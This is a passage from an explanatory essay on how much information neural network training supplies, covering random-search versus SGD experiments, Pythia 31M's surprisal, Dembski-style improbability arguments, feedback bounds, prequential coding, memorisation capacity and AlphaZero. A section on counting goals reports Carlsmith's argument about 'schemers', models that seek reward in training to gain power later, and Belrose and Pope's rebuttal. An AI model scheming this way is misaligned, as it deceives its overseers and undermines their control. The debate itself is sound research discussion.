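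With 30 digits, the typical random solution of the base network got 28.5% of new images right, against 55.9% for SGD. With 600 digits, the scores were 75.0% and 81.7%, so the gap fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. The table gives this gap for each case, with the gap for full gradient descent in brackets.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 (30.2) | 11.7 (16.6) | 6.7 (13.5) |
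| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 (25.7) | 6.5 (8.3) | 7.1 (12.6) |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 (28.6) | 14.9 (15.4) | 10.2 (11.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 (27.1) | 7.3 (14.4) | 8.4 (9.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 (21.2) | 6.1 (11.3) | 6.8 (5.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 (27.8) | 14.9 (15.5) | 11.7 (11.5) |

Every gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but most of the drop came before 300. Between 300 and 600, the gap to SGD grew slightly in three of the six cases. The gap to SGD was still above 10 points for both wider networks. Some of these changes may be noise, because the scores of repeated SGD runs often varied by several points.

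The 6.7-point gap is also small partly because SGD did worse than full gradient descent, which scored 88.5% on the same 600 digits. With 30 digits, the typical random solution made about 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent. With 600 digits it made about 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of full gradient descent grew. On the clothing pictures, the same ratio for the base network fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. More data brings the two methods closer in percentage points, but these experiments don't show that the difference goes to zero.

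Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues had earlier found that the frequencies of functions under SGD and Bayesian sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 20,000. The effect of width remains unclear. Wider networks from random search did slightly better in five of the six comparisons by Pakman and colleagues. Peleg and Hein saw almost no effect, and Alexander and colleagues proved that greater width does harm in their setting.

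### Why a small gap can hide many bits

With more training examples, the random solutions also became more alike. The curve of log g against test score narrowed in every case, so unusual scores became rarer. The same gap in accuracy therefore corresponds to more bits of surprisal when the training set is larger.

Near its peak, such a curve is roughly a parabola, so its drop in height is proportional to its curvature times the square of the distance from the peak. Cutting the gap from 27.4 to 6.7 points divides that square by about 17. If the curvature rose by the same factor, SGD's score would be just as improbable among random solutions as before. Pakman and colleagues show that the curvature rises, but they don't calculate how many bits separate the typical solution from SGD's solutions.

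Even if the gap were zero, the methods could find different functions. Two classifiers that each get 80% of images right can disagree on up to 40% of them. If the functions also matched, the amount of information in the weights could still differ, as it did in the bowl with two weights.

The networks are also tiny. The largest that Pakman and colleagues studied has about 1/200 as many weights as Pythia 31M, and each weight has only two possible values. They chose these networks because they could estimate the counts for them, and they do not claim to model large-scale training.

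### What a test on a language model would need

For a language model, the Wang–Landau method would take an enormous amount of computation. Even a billion steps, each testing the model on a million tokens, would require processing 10^15 tokens. Pythia also has continuous weights, so the walk would have to use the distribution of starting weights instead of counting settings. Experimenters would need to show that walks from very different starting points give the same answer. Otherwise, the walks might only be exploring weights close to a model that gradient descent had already found.

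The target region would also need a different definition, because language models don't predict every token correctly and so can't meet a "no training errors" test. One could instead require both groups of models to have the same training loss, within a stated tolerance. The margin results are a reason to try several tolerances, since a loose one could let in many random solutions that are worse than anything training produces.

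The experiment would also need many training runs with different random seeds and a way to compare the models' behaviour as well as their average loss. For example, one could measure the KL divergence between the models' predictions on new text. If training were a fair draw, a trained model and a randomly drawn one should typically differ by about as much as two trained models do.

A test that needs less compute would use a small language model on an artificial task with two known kinds of solution. Experimenters could estimate the total volume of each kind, including distant copies, and count how often training finds it. If one kind had 1,000 times the volume of the other but training found each in half of the runs, training would favour the smaller kind by a factor of 1,000 relative to volume, or about 10 bits. This would directly measure the density ratio that Scherlis and Belrose use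 in their version of the volume hypothesis.

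## The view that the calculation is uninformative because nobody searches at random

Experiments comparing random search with training have all used small networks. Nobody will ever try to find a language model by drawing weights at random, and critics argue that the chance of success is therefore uninformative about training.

The probability of an outcome depends on the process that produces it, and the figure of 1 in 10 to the power 360 million is the chance that a single random draw of weights lands close to Pythia 31M. Training draws weights at random only once, at initialisation, and then makes 143,000 small corrections, each of which depends on the earlier ones. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares calculations that ignore such steps to the claim that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Gyges agrees that an untrained network has astronomically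 poor odds of doing anything useful, but compares one that did to a Boltzmann brain, a complete brain that forms by chance, and considers such odds irrelevant to anything people might build.

### Equal surprisal, unequal difficulty

Suppose that only one of the toy network's 1,024 settings passes the test, so passing has a surprisal of 10 bits. If the loss is the number of wrong weights, a search can flip the weights one at a time, keep each change that lowers the loss, and find the answer after measuring the loss at most 11 times. If every failing setting has the same loss instead, the loss doesn't show which changes help, and the search has to try about 512 settings on average, even if it never repeats one. With 1,000 weights, the first search needs at most 1,001 measurements and the second about 2^999.

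The critics are right that the surprisal can't measure how hard the target is to reach, because it is the same in both cases.

In a network with continuous weights, the gradient provides hints for all the weights at once. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, takes only a few times as much work as computing the loss. Estimating the gradient by nudging each weight separately and measuring the loss again would take about 30 million measurements for Pythia 31M.

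Another option is to move all the weights a short way in a random direction. On an even slope, the result depends on the angle θ between that direction and the steepest way down:

fall in loss = step length × steepness × cos θ

In n dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size, because the squares of a direction's n components add up to 1 and so average 1/n. In three dimensions, a random step therefore makes more than half as much progress as a gradient step of the same length. With Pythia's 30 million weights, it makes about 1/5,500 as much. Half of all random steps go uphill.

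Random steps do even worse when the loss surface is curved, because long steps overshoot. Suppose the surface is a round bowl, with loss proportional to the squared distance from the bottom. A search that picks a random line through its current position and moves to the lowest point on that line removes an average of 1/n of the remaining loss, where n is the number of weights. With 30 million weights, it needs about 21 million such moves to halve the loss, whereas one gradient step of the right length reaches the bottom.

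Yet even this clumsy search needs far fewer tries than blind guessing. Suppose we draw a point uniformly from the ball centred on the bottom of the bowl and reaching out to the current position. The chance that the loss there is at most half the current loss is 2^(−n/2), or about 1 in 10 to the power 4.5 million. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with n for blind guessing, but only in proportion to n for the search along random lines. Real losses are much less regular than a bowl, but the success of training shows that they have enough slope to follow.

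### Counting arguments against evolution

Gyges sees the same mistake in an argument made by creationists, who count the possible proteins or genomes, assert that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that nature could never have found one at random. They often attach a number, such as 1 in 10^77 or 1 in 10^150.

Gyges has two main objections. The first is that although mutations are random, natural selection tends to keep the useful ones, so organisms aren't random draws. The second is that things that work tend to resemble other things that work. Our red and green vision proteins, for example, are about 96% similar, so the green one is fairly easy to reach from the red one, though very unlikely to form from scratch. The size of the search space doesn't matter if a smooth enough series of improvements leads to something that works.

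Both objections also apply to random weight search, which likewise ignores feedback and the similarity between good solutions. But creationists use the small probability to deny that evolution could have produced the result, and Scherlis and Belrose make no such claim about training. Gyges also writes that each round of selection removes noise and adds information. So a reader can accept Gyges's argument against treating all the steps as a single leap and still ask how much information the steps add in total.

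### Specified complexity

William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, tried to make the argument from improbability rigorous. He says an event has specified complexity if it is very improbable and also fits a pattern with a short description. A Shakespearean sonnet meets both conditions, but a single letter is not improbable enough, and a long string of random letters fits no such pattern.

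One version of the measure is

specified complexity = −log2(10^120 × φ(T) × P(T))

Here P(T) is the probability of the pattern T by chance, and φ(T) is the number of patterns at least as simple to describe, which allows for the many simple patterns that would have impressed us. The factor 10^120 is a limit on how many elementary operations the observable universe could have performed, which allows for the many opportunities for such a pattern to occur. Dembski infers design if the result is above 1. For the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that some bacteria swim with, he puts φ(T) at no more than 10^20, so P(T) would have to be less than half of 10^−140.

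Dembski gets such a low probability by assuming that the parts of the flagellum came together entirely at random, which biologists don't believe either. Rejecting this assumption doesn't favour design over evolution. A similar calculation could give grounds for rejecting blind drawing as the source of a large trained network, and the right conclusion would be that some other process produced it. We know that this process was gradient descent and that people wrote the program, but we didn't learn either fact from the probability.

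In 2003, Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit criticised Dembski for using "complexity", "information" and "improbability" interchangeably. People risk the same mistake with neural networks when they take an improbability as a measure of the bits training supplied, and then of the bits the weights hold.

### Active information

Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks later proposed a measure that compares two searches. Let p be the probability that blind search hits the target and q the probability that the search under study does. Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, sets out their three definitions, which in this notation are:

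- endogenous information = log2(1/p)
- exogenous information = log2(1/q)
- active information = log2(q/p)

The first measures the difficulty for blind search, the second measures the difficulty that remains, and the third is the difference. If training always succeeds, q is 1 and the active information is log2(1/p), just as in the inference about neural networks. For the toy network, this is 8 bits when four settings pass. If training succeeds half the time, the active information is 7 bits.

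*Conserved active information* (Chen and Díaz-Pachón, 2025) describes active information as the problem-specific information that a programmer adds to a search, but one of its examples shows that active information can rise without a programmer adding any such information. The example is a random walk on a network whose points all have the same number of connections. The walk starts from a distribution that rarely hits the target and ends up equally likely to be at any point. If this raises the target's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the active information is 6.6 bits, even though the walk's steps don't depend on where the target is.

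Making more draws has a similar effect. A thousand blind draws are almost a thousand times as likely to hit a tiny target as one draw, which amounts to about 10 bits of active information. A positive value therefore shows only that one process is more likely to hit the target than another, not that it was given information about where the target is.

Critics have also objected to the baseline. *Bernoulli's Principle of Insufficient Reason and Conservation of Information in Computer Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) defends a uniform distribution as the right choice when nothing is known about the target or the structure of the space. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already objected to treating this choice as neutral in *Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007). Not knowing how nature produces genomes is no reason to assume a uniform distribution over them.

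In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) show that a simple search can beat this baseline. They imagine a "bug" with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. The target is the fittest of the 4^1000 possible sequences, so its surprisal is 2,000 bits. The bug starts at a random sequence. At each step it looks at the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one base, and moves to the fittest of them if that one is fitter than its own.

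After a single step, the bug is about 3,001 times as likely as a blind draw to hit the target, because it succeeds from the target and from any of its 3,000 neighbours. This advantage amounts to 11.6 bits of active information. On the smoothest possible landscape, the bug reaches the target in 49 steps from about 10^107 starting points, which gives about 356 bits. Even when English gave every sequence a random fitness, the bug typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of the others.

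Felsenstein and English add that real fitness landscapes are much smoother than random ones because of ordinary physics. Distant parts of a system usually interact only weakly, so one change seldom alters the effects of all the others. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes Winston Ewert, who worked with Dembski and Marks, conceding that this smoothness would be a source of some active information.

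Proponents can still ask where the smooth landscape came from. They argue that each source of information needs an earlier one, and *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) quotes a statement that this regress points to an intelligent designer. Felsenstein and English reply that anyone who thinks a designer chose the laws of physics should raise that with cosmologists. The formula can't settle the question, since log2(q/p) has the same value whatever made q larger than p.

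### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

Dembski also relied on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These concern algorithms that look for good solutions by testing candidates one at a time, without repeats. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, all such algorithms do only as well as blind guessing with the same number of tests.

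The average gives every assignment of scores equal weight, but the result also holds whenever shuffling the scores among the candidates doesn't change an assignment's probability. For the toy network, this would be like writing the 1,024 losses on cards and dealing them out to the settings at random. Knowing one setting's loss then doesn't help predict its neighbours' losses, so following a downward trend is no better than guessing.

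Almost all possible assignments are like this. A typical pass-or-fail rule for 300-bit strings can't be described in much less than the 2^300 bits needed to list the result for every string. A neural network's loss is computed by a much shorter program from a finite data set, and small changes to the weights usually change the loss only slightly.

Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, examined the assumptions behind Dembski's use of the no-free-lunch theorems and concluded that the argument is irrelevant to evolutionary biology. The theorems also don't show that gradient descent can't work. They do imply that an algorithm can't beat blind guessing on average unless the problems have some structure it can use.

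Blind guessing also works better than people often assume when the target fills a large share of the space. *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes a calculation by English that 916 random draws have a 99.99% chance of finding a point better than 99% of the space, whatever the size of the space. Landing in the top 1% has a surprisal of only 6.6 bits, while a trained language model's region is such a small share of the space that blind guessing is hopeless.

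### Functional information

Biologists who accept evolution use the same logarithm. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003, and Chen and Díaz-Pachón cite it as a measure that looks only at the fraction of configurations that work. The definition is

functional information = −log2(F)

where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as some chosen level. If one in a million random RNA molecules binds to a target with at least a certain strength, reaching that strength takes about 20 bits. If only one in a billion binds twice as strongly, that takes about 30 bits. The figure always depends on the function, because a molecule that is excellent at one task may be useless at another.

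Like optimisation power, functional information counts all results at least as good as the chosen level. It does not indicate how a molecule arose. In 2023, researchers including Robert Hazen proposed that functional information increases whenever a system generates many configurations and selects among them for function. They therefore expect selection to produce high values, whereas Dembski treats a very low probability as evidence against unguided evolution.

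### Counting the goals an AI might have

A related dispute concerns whether training could produce "schemers", which Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines as models that seek high reward during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith considers an argument based on the number of possible goals. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins when training rewards that. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or almost anything else, because behaving well during training would help it get what it wants later. There seem to be more possible schemers, so training may be more likely to produce one.

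Carlsmith doesn't accept this argument as it stands. Cars aren't hard to build just because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each gradient step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would overcome the difference, and large training runs have far more steps than that. Carlsmith instead gives weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which we should take the possibility of scheming seriously because many different goals could lead to it and we don't know what training favours.

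Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They make a parallel argument that neural networks can't generalise, using a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit the 992 training examples, and nearly all of those give wrong answers to most other problems. By this count, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

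Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when we have no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the only two categories are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that, before seeing any evidence about neural networks, it would have been reasonable to give substantial weight to the idea that they would fail to generalise. Being wrong about this doesn't show that agnostic reasoning is always bad. Carlsmith added that if we have evidence that training disfavours schemers, we should examine it directly, because it could easily outweigh the count.

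*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem of dividing up outcomes with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

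One commenter on that post suggested avoiding this ambiguity by considering every possible setting of the weights in a huge network, and predicted that very few of the superintelligent ones would be friendly. The post's author replied that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, but evolution often produces legs. The fraction is meaningful if we specify how to sample, but to predict what a different process will produce, we need to know what that process selects for.

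Gyges praises Belrose and Pope's criticism and extends it to Yudkowsky's argument that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, which Gyges considers essentially a counting argument. Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defend a different version of such arguments that gives simpler goals more weight. They think most of the weight would still fall on goals we don't want.

### How Belrose can hold both positions

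Belrose co-wrote the essay against counting arguments and, less than a year later, the estimate of the chance of drawing Pythia 31M. The two are consistent because the estimate gives the probability of a region under a stated distribution and doesn't predict what training will do, while the essay argues against assuming that training is equally likely to produce any function or goal on a list.

The addition example counts each function once, however much of the weight space it occupies, while Scherlis and Belrose measure how much of the weight space a model's neighbourhood occupies. Suppose that one generalising function fills a thousandth of the space, and that 10^12 functions that only memorise the examples each fill a fraction of 10^−20. Together the memorising functions fill a fraction of 10^−8, so a random draw is 100,000 times as likely to produce the generalising function as a memorising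 one.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes a similar point in defence of counting arguments. He argues that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so a correct count doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise. Belrose can't dismiss this kind of counting entirely, because the volume hypothesis also uses volumes to predict what training will find. If schemers filled most of the low-loss region, the hypothesis would give a reason to expect scheming. Belrose and Pope's case therefore also depends on their evidence about which functions training favours, such as those whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly.

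### Measuring distance from chance

The general reply to the critics is that a baseline can serve as a reference point without describing what happened. In Gyges's analogy, a house a mile away is still a mile away even though nobody gets there in one step. Likewise, log2(1/p) measures how far a result is from what blind drawing would produce, whether the search took one draw or 143,000 steps.

For neural networks, the baseline is also less arbitrary than a uniform distribution over genomes, because every training run starts with weights drawn from the baseline, whereas nothing in nature draws a whole genome uniformly. If the target region is the set of all weights that fit the training data, p is the probability that the network fits the data before its first update.

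The objection defeats the claim that training was unlikely to succeed. That claim depends on q, the success rate of training, which can be close to 1 even when p is tiny, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

The objection that nobody searches at random also defeats the claim that training picks a network arbitrarily from an enormous collection. The loss guides training, and the experiments with SGD and guess-and-check show that training can favour some solutions over others that fit the same examples. Chance still affects the result through the starting weights and the order of the data, but a small p doesn't show how much.

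The target region is small under the starting distribution even though nobody searches at random. Its size depends on the network, the distribution and how the region is defined, and it would be the same if nobody ever trained the network. When training reliably reaches such a small region, luck is an implausible explanation, so the cause must lie in the data, the algorithm or the computation.

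## Whether the bits come from the data, the algorithm or the computation

One version of the inference from improbability to information holds exactly, and it has a short proof.

### A limit on search with feedback

Suppose that a target is unknown, in the sense that no answer chosen in advance hits it with a probability above p. A search receives b bits of feedback about the target and then gives one final answer. Its probability of success, q, obeys

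q ≤ p × 2^b

The bound holds because a blind searcher could run the same program and flip a coin whenever the program expects a bit of feedback. The flips are independent of the target, so with probability 2^−b they all match the feedback that the real search would have received. In that case the program does exactly what it would have done in the real search, and succeeds if the real search does. The blind searcher therefore succeeds with probability at least q × 2^−b. Without feedback, no searcher can succeed with probability greater than p, so q × 2^−b is at most p, which means q is at most p × 2^b.

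Taking logarithms turns the bound into b ≥ log2(q/p). Dembski and Marks call the right-hand side active information, so when the target is unknown, active information can't exceed the feedback. A search that always succeeds needs at least log2(1/p) bits of feedback.

The bound also accounts for the roughly 10 bits that a search gains by making a thousand blind draws instead of one. The search has to test the draws to find which one, if any, succeeded first. The tests have 1,001 possible results, so they provide about 10 bits of feedback.

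### A lock with 100 dials

Suppose a lock has 100 dials, each set to 0 or 1, and its maker chose the combination by flipping coins. A random guess opens it with probability 2^−100, so random guessing takes about 2^100 tries on average, or about 10^30.

Now suppose the lock also displays how many dials are right. The searcher can start with all the dials at 0, turn them one at a time and keep each change that raises the number, which opens the lock within 101 tries. A search can correct the toy network's weights one at a time in the same way.

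The searcher needs far fewer tries but still gets all the feedback that the bound requires. Each combination produces a different sequence of numbers on the display, so there are 2^100 possible sequences, and seeing one supplies 100 bits. If the display counted only the first 60 dials, the searcher could work out those settings but would have to guess the other 40, with a 2^−40 chance of being right. The bound gives the same figure, since 2^−100 × 2^60 = 2^−40.

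The bound also applies to cleverer strategies. The display has 101 possible readings, from 0 to 100, so each reading carries at most 6.66 bits. Fifteen readings together carry less than 100 bits, so no strategy can guarantee finding the combination after 15.

Blind search gets much less useful feedback. It is like trying combinations on an ordinary lock, which either opens or stays shut. Almost every try fails, and each failure rules out only one of 10^30 combinations.

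A program with the combination built in opens the lock on the first try, without any feedback. This doesn't violate the bound, because the target is no longer unknown: whoever wrote the program already had the 100 bits. If the maker flips coins for a new combination, the same program has only a 2^−100 chance of opening the lock. A program that contains just the first 70 settings needs feedback only about the other 30.

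### How much a program can supply

*Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (English, 2000) derives a limit on what a program can contribute in this way. The limit applies to programs that look up a function's values one at a time, choosing each point before seeing its value. An optimiser looks for good values, while a learner tries to predict each value before looking it up.

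Let x be the list of the function's values in their standard order, and y the same values in the order in which the program looks them up. English proves that the Kolmogorov complexities of x and y differ by at most about the complexity of the program. Running the program on x generates y, so y can't be much more complex than x and the program together. One can also recover x from y by running the program on every possible list until one produces y. Only x does, because different lists always produce different sequences. Describing this procedure takes little more than the program and y, so x can't be much more complex than those two together.

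English concludes that an optimiser or learner supplies at most roughly its own length in algorithmic information. This limit matters because a typical function, like a typical pass-or-fail rule, has no description much shorter than a list of its values. A program that predicted all of them would have to be about as long as the list, like the program with the combination built in.

The theorem is about the sequence of values that a program looks up, not about the weights of a network. But a similar limit for weights follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If the same training program, data and random seed always give the same weights, then

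K(weights) ≤ K(program) + K(data) + length of the seed + a constant

because running the program is one way to produce the weights. Training programs are short compared with the data. Even a megabyte of code is only 8 million bits, less than 1% of the 1.2 billion bits estimated for Pythia 31M. If the weights really had a Kolmogorov complexity anywhere near that figure, nearly all of it would have to come from the training text.

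### Pythia's training text

The text contains far more information than that. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists an estimate of 1.69 nats per token for the loss that would remain on language however large the model and its training set. The estimate comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of data. At 1.69 nats, or about 2.44 bits, per token, about 490 million tokens contain 1.2 billion bits of information.

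Pythia was trained for 143,000 steps, so 490 million tokens would be only about 3,400 per step. The commonly reported figure is about 2 million tokens per step, or about 300 billion in total. That much text contains roughly 730 billion bits, about 600 times the estimated surprisal of 1.2 billion bits. The 730 billion figure is crude because the Chinchilla law describes other text, divided into tokens differently. But even if it were ten times too high, the text would contain far more bits than the estimated surprisal.

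So training had access to more than enough feedback, but the bound doesn't measure how much of it was stored in the weights. If a lock displayed a page of an encyclopedia after every try, along with the number of correct dials, the searcher could receive millions of bits but would have to remember only 100. Pythia 31M can't have stored 730 billion bits, because its weights take up only 976 million.

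Applying the bound to a network also requires assuming that two probabilities are equal, as they are for the lock. A random guess matches a given combination with probability 2^−100, and a given guess matches a random combination with the same probability. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the first kind of probability, where the target is fixed and the weights are random, but the bound uses the second, where the guess is fixed and the target is unknown.

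If most large collections of English text lead to similar language models, a model trained on one collection would already be close to the target for another. Training on the second would then need much less feedback than the surprisal suggests. Treating 1.2 billion bits as a minimum assumes that no model prepared in advance would have a better chance of success than a random draw has of landing near Pythia.

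### Sending labels without sending weights

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier tried to measure more directly how much a network learns from its data. They returned to Hinton and van Camp's problem of sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. With ten possible labels, sending each one separately takes 3.32 bits. The total is 199,000 bits for the 60,000 MNIST digits and 166,000 bits for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Sending a digit classifier's weights at 32 bits each would take more than 8.6 million bits, at least 43 times as many as sending the MNIST labels themselves.

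Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", used the fewest bits of the methods tested, and it never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first batch of labels, and both sides then train identical networks on it, using the same random seed. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch, so a label takes few bits if the network gives it a high probability. Both sides then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats. This took 4,100 bits for MNIST and 45,300 for CIFAR-10, or 2% and 27% of the bits needed to send the labels separately. Bits-back coding took 22,200 and 89,000 bits.

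The length of a prequential code is the sum of the labels' surprisals, and the chain rule breaks log2(1/p) into the same kind of sum. The prequential code takes each label's probability from a network trained on the earlier labels, whereas the Bayesian calculation uses the share of random networks fitting those earlier labels that also predict the new one. The code length is therefore a counterpart, for gradient descent, to what Bernstein and Yue call information content.

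By the end, the receiver has both the labels and the trained network. Blier and Ollivier suggest separating the two:

information in the weights = prequential code length − final loss on the training labels

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who doesn't have the trained weights, and the second is the number needed for someone who does. By this measure, their best digit classifier holds at most 4,100 bits about the labels, or less than one bit for every 14 digits.

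This formula was only a heuristic, because the code encodes only the labels, not the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of it in which the difference is, on average, at least the mutual information between the labels and the weights, given the inputs. The proof assumes that the network gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone who knew the training process could by inferring them from the weights. They can't check this assumption directly, and they say it fails for networks that fit the data poorly or memorise it too completely. In their experiments with 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the difference correlated at about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance.

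Mutual information leaves out information that comes from randomness in training. If the random seed determines which of the toy network's four passing settings training finds, 2 of the 10 bits in an exact setting come from the seed and carry no information about the labels.

Pythia's surprisal may include many bits that only distinguish the model from others that training on the same text with different random seeds could have produced.

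### What random labels put into the weights

Random labels are a useful test of these measures. Blier and Ollivier prove that any given code has a probability below 0.1% of saving more than about 11 of the 199,316 bits in 60,000 random digit labels. They also trained a network on random labels with a method that minimises the total length of a bits-back code. The trained network gave every label the same probability and stored nothing in its weights. They concluded that no learning had occurred.

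That conclusion doesn't apply to every network trained on random labels. Ordinary SGD can fit such labels perfectly, as they note. The prequential code then doesn't compress the labels, because earlier labels don't help to predict later ones, but the final training loss is close to zero, so their formula gives about 199,000 bits in the weights. That is the right figure for how much information the weights contain about the training labels, since anyone with the images and the network can recover all of them.

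*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a measure of generalisable information, calculated by subtracting the loss on test data, rather than training data, from the prequential code length. A network that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on new ones, so its test loss cancels the code length and the measure is zero.

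Surprisal is a good guide to stored information when the labels are random. For n random yes-or-no labels, the surprisal of fitting them by guess-and-check is at least n bits on average, whatever the architecture. If training fits them all, the weights hold n bits about them. With meaningful labels, the final weights may also reflect the biases of the architecture and optimiser, so the surprisal can differ from the amount of information the weights hold about the labels.

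### Bits memorised per parameter

Morris and colleagues used random strings for the same reason. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. They trained a model on many such strings, then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the model's predictions. They counted the reduction in bits as the amount memorised. A large enough model memorised small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off at a maximum.

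A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits with 16-bit training and 27 million with 32-bit training. Across all the models tested in both formats, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16 bits and 3.83 at 32 bits. Doubling the bits per weight raised the average by only about 9%. Morris and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings.

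Other experiments give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter using made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged, and found that one stored 2 bits per parameter.

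In several of the adapter tests with the largest data sets, the measured amount of memorisation was zero. The adapters had learned what random strings look like in general, which in one case shortened the encoding of an unseen string from 1,068 bits to about 840. But after 16,000 steps, no training string had an encoding shorter than 704 bits, and only reductions below that level count as memorisation. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the task, the length of training and the definition of memorisation.

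Pythia 31M could store about 117 million bits at 3.83 bits per parameter, or about 24 million at 0.78. These are about a tenth and a fiftieth of its estimated surprisal. Both rates come from other models, and real text may not fill a model's capacity in the same way. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they memorised less of it and generalised better. Even so, the surprisal is about ten times even the larger capacity estimate, which is a strong reason not to treat it as the amount of training text stored in the weights.

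### AlphaZero

So far, the bits could come from the data, from whoever wrote the program, or from the random seed. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that plays chess and other board games better than any human, is harder to explain. It had no training set and learned by playing against itself, starting from the rules.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out in a post that a random seed and a short program containing only the rules and the learning algorithm are in principle enough to reproduce everything about AlphaZero. According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, while the network has tens of millions of parameters. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, however complicated its weights look.

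Drawing a network like AlphaZero's at random probably has a very high surprisal. At Pythia's estimated 39 bits per weight, the surprisal for a network with 20 million weights would be 780 million bits. That rate may not apply to a chess network, but even 1 bit per weight would give 20 million bits, more than twice the size of a megabyte of code. Surprisal sets an upper limit on the complexity of typical networks in a region, but a trained network can be far below that limit, as AlphaZero shows.

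The bound on feedback doesn't help show where these bits come from. AlphaZero receives the result of every game it plays, but its program computes those results from the rules, so they add no outside information. The rules also determine which weights play well, so the target isn't unknown in the sense the proof requires, and the minimum amount of outside feedback is zero.

Suppose the maker of a different lock multiplies two prime numbers, each 50 binary digits long, and engraves the product on the lock. The combination is the two primes, with the smaller one first. The engraving determines the combination, so a computer can factor the number and open the lock on the first try. Someone with only pencil and paper would get almost no help from the engraving, although it contains all the information needed.

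Anyone with unlimited computing power could also use the rules of chess to find perfect play by checking every possible game. AlphaZero's training replaces this impossible calculation with a very large but feasible one, and its weights store the results. Computation explains how training reached such an improbable region of weight space, but by the usual definitions it didn't add any information. In Shannon's theory, a deterministic process can't increase entropy, and it can increase Kolmogorov complexity only by about the length of its program.

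Finzi and colleagues think it misses the point to say that AlphaZero learned little or nothing. They argue that the standard definitions of information fail here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For an observer with limited computing power, a description of the training program is a poor substitute for the trained network. ARC's related idea is to describe AlphaZero by a series of programs, from a short one that takes a very long time to run to longer ones that run faster.

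### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity", for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data and generate similar data within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

length of the program + average of log2(1/P(X))

where X is the data set and P(X) is the probability that the program gives it. This is the same trade-off that Hinton and van Camp used between the cost of a model and the cost of its errors. The length of P* is the epiplexity. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data still look to such an observer.

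A million coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability. A string of a million ones has little of either. English text has plenty of both, since a good language model is a long program and still can't predict every word.

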